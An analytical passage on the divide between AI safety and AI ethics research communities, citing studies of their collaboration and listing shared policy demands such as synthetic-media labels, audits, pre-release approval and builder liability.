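Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the two camps should work together whether or not they share a principle. They define the field as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so work on bias, privacy and the use of art without consent counts as AI safety alongside work on terrorism or runaway machines. They want researchers on both kinds of harm to take part in political discussions, and they want each effort judged on its merits. This would stop officials from excluding a harm by definition, but officials would still have to estimate p and M to decide which harm to fund first.

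Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, worry that if people equate safety with preventing extinction, those who doubt that danger will resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a practical engineering problem. The range of topics is partly a result of their method, since they searched for words such as "robust" and, as they acknowledge, left out the online forums where much AI safety discussion happens.

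The two groups do not often work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields.

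The separation may be smaller than it sounds. The study classified papers by keywords, and 51 per cent of the authors in its network fell into a mixed category. Co-authorship also doesn't show what people would ask a legislature to do. The study cites broad support for the moratorium proposed in a 2023 letter as evidence of common ground, although DAIR's founder attacked that letter.

Roytburg and Miller describe an objection from each side. Ethics researchers make the distraction argument, while safety researchers say calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller think the two approaches need each other, since a system nobody can control won't stay just. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) attributes the split partly to different ideas of what counts as knowledge and warns against explaining it by money alone. If that is right, more joint conferences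 may not help much.

The camps have nevertheless asked for several of the same measures:

- **Labels on synthetic media.** The pause letter's signatories and DAIR both wanted them.
- **Outside scrutiny.** The signatories asked for independent audits, and AI Now for independent testing throughout a system's life.
- **Approval before release.** The zero-trust groups took drug regulation as their guide, as did Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute.
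- **Legal responsibility for builders.** The signatories wanted liability for harm caused by AI, and DAIR wanted companies to answer for their products.

The economists Chisholm and Clarke, writing about environmental policy, recommended "dual purpose" measures, which do some good even if they fail in their main aim. An outside test for both discrimination and attempts to escape human control would be one, since the results on discrimination would be useful even if runaway AI never appeared. The camps would still have to agree on what the testers look for, because time spent trying to provoke an escape can't be spent measuring who loses jobs to a biased program.

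The critics do not see a pause in training as a dual-purpose measure, because it would leave existing systems running. Police could have kept making arrests based on face matches, and Workday's customers could have kept rejecting applicants, throughout the six months the signatories asked for. Bans on facial recognition address existing systems but do almost nothing to stop a more capable AI system from escaping control.
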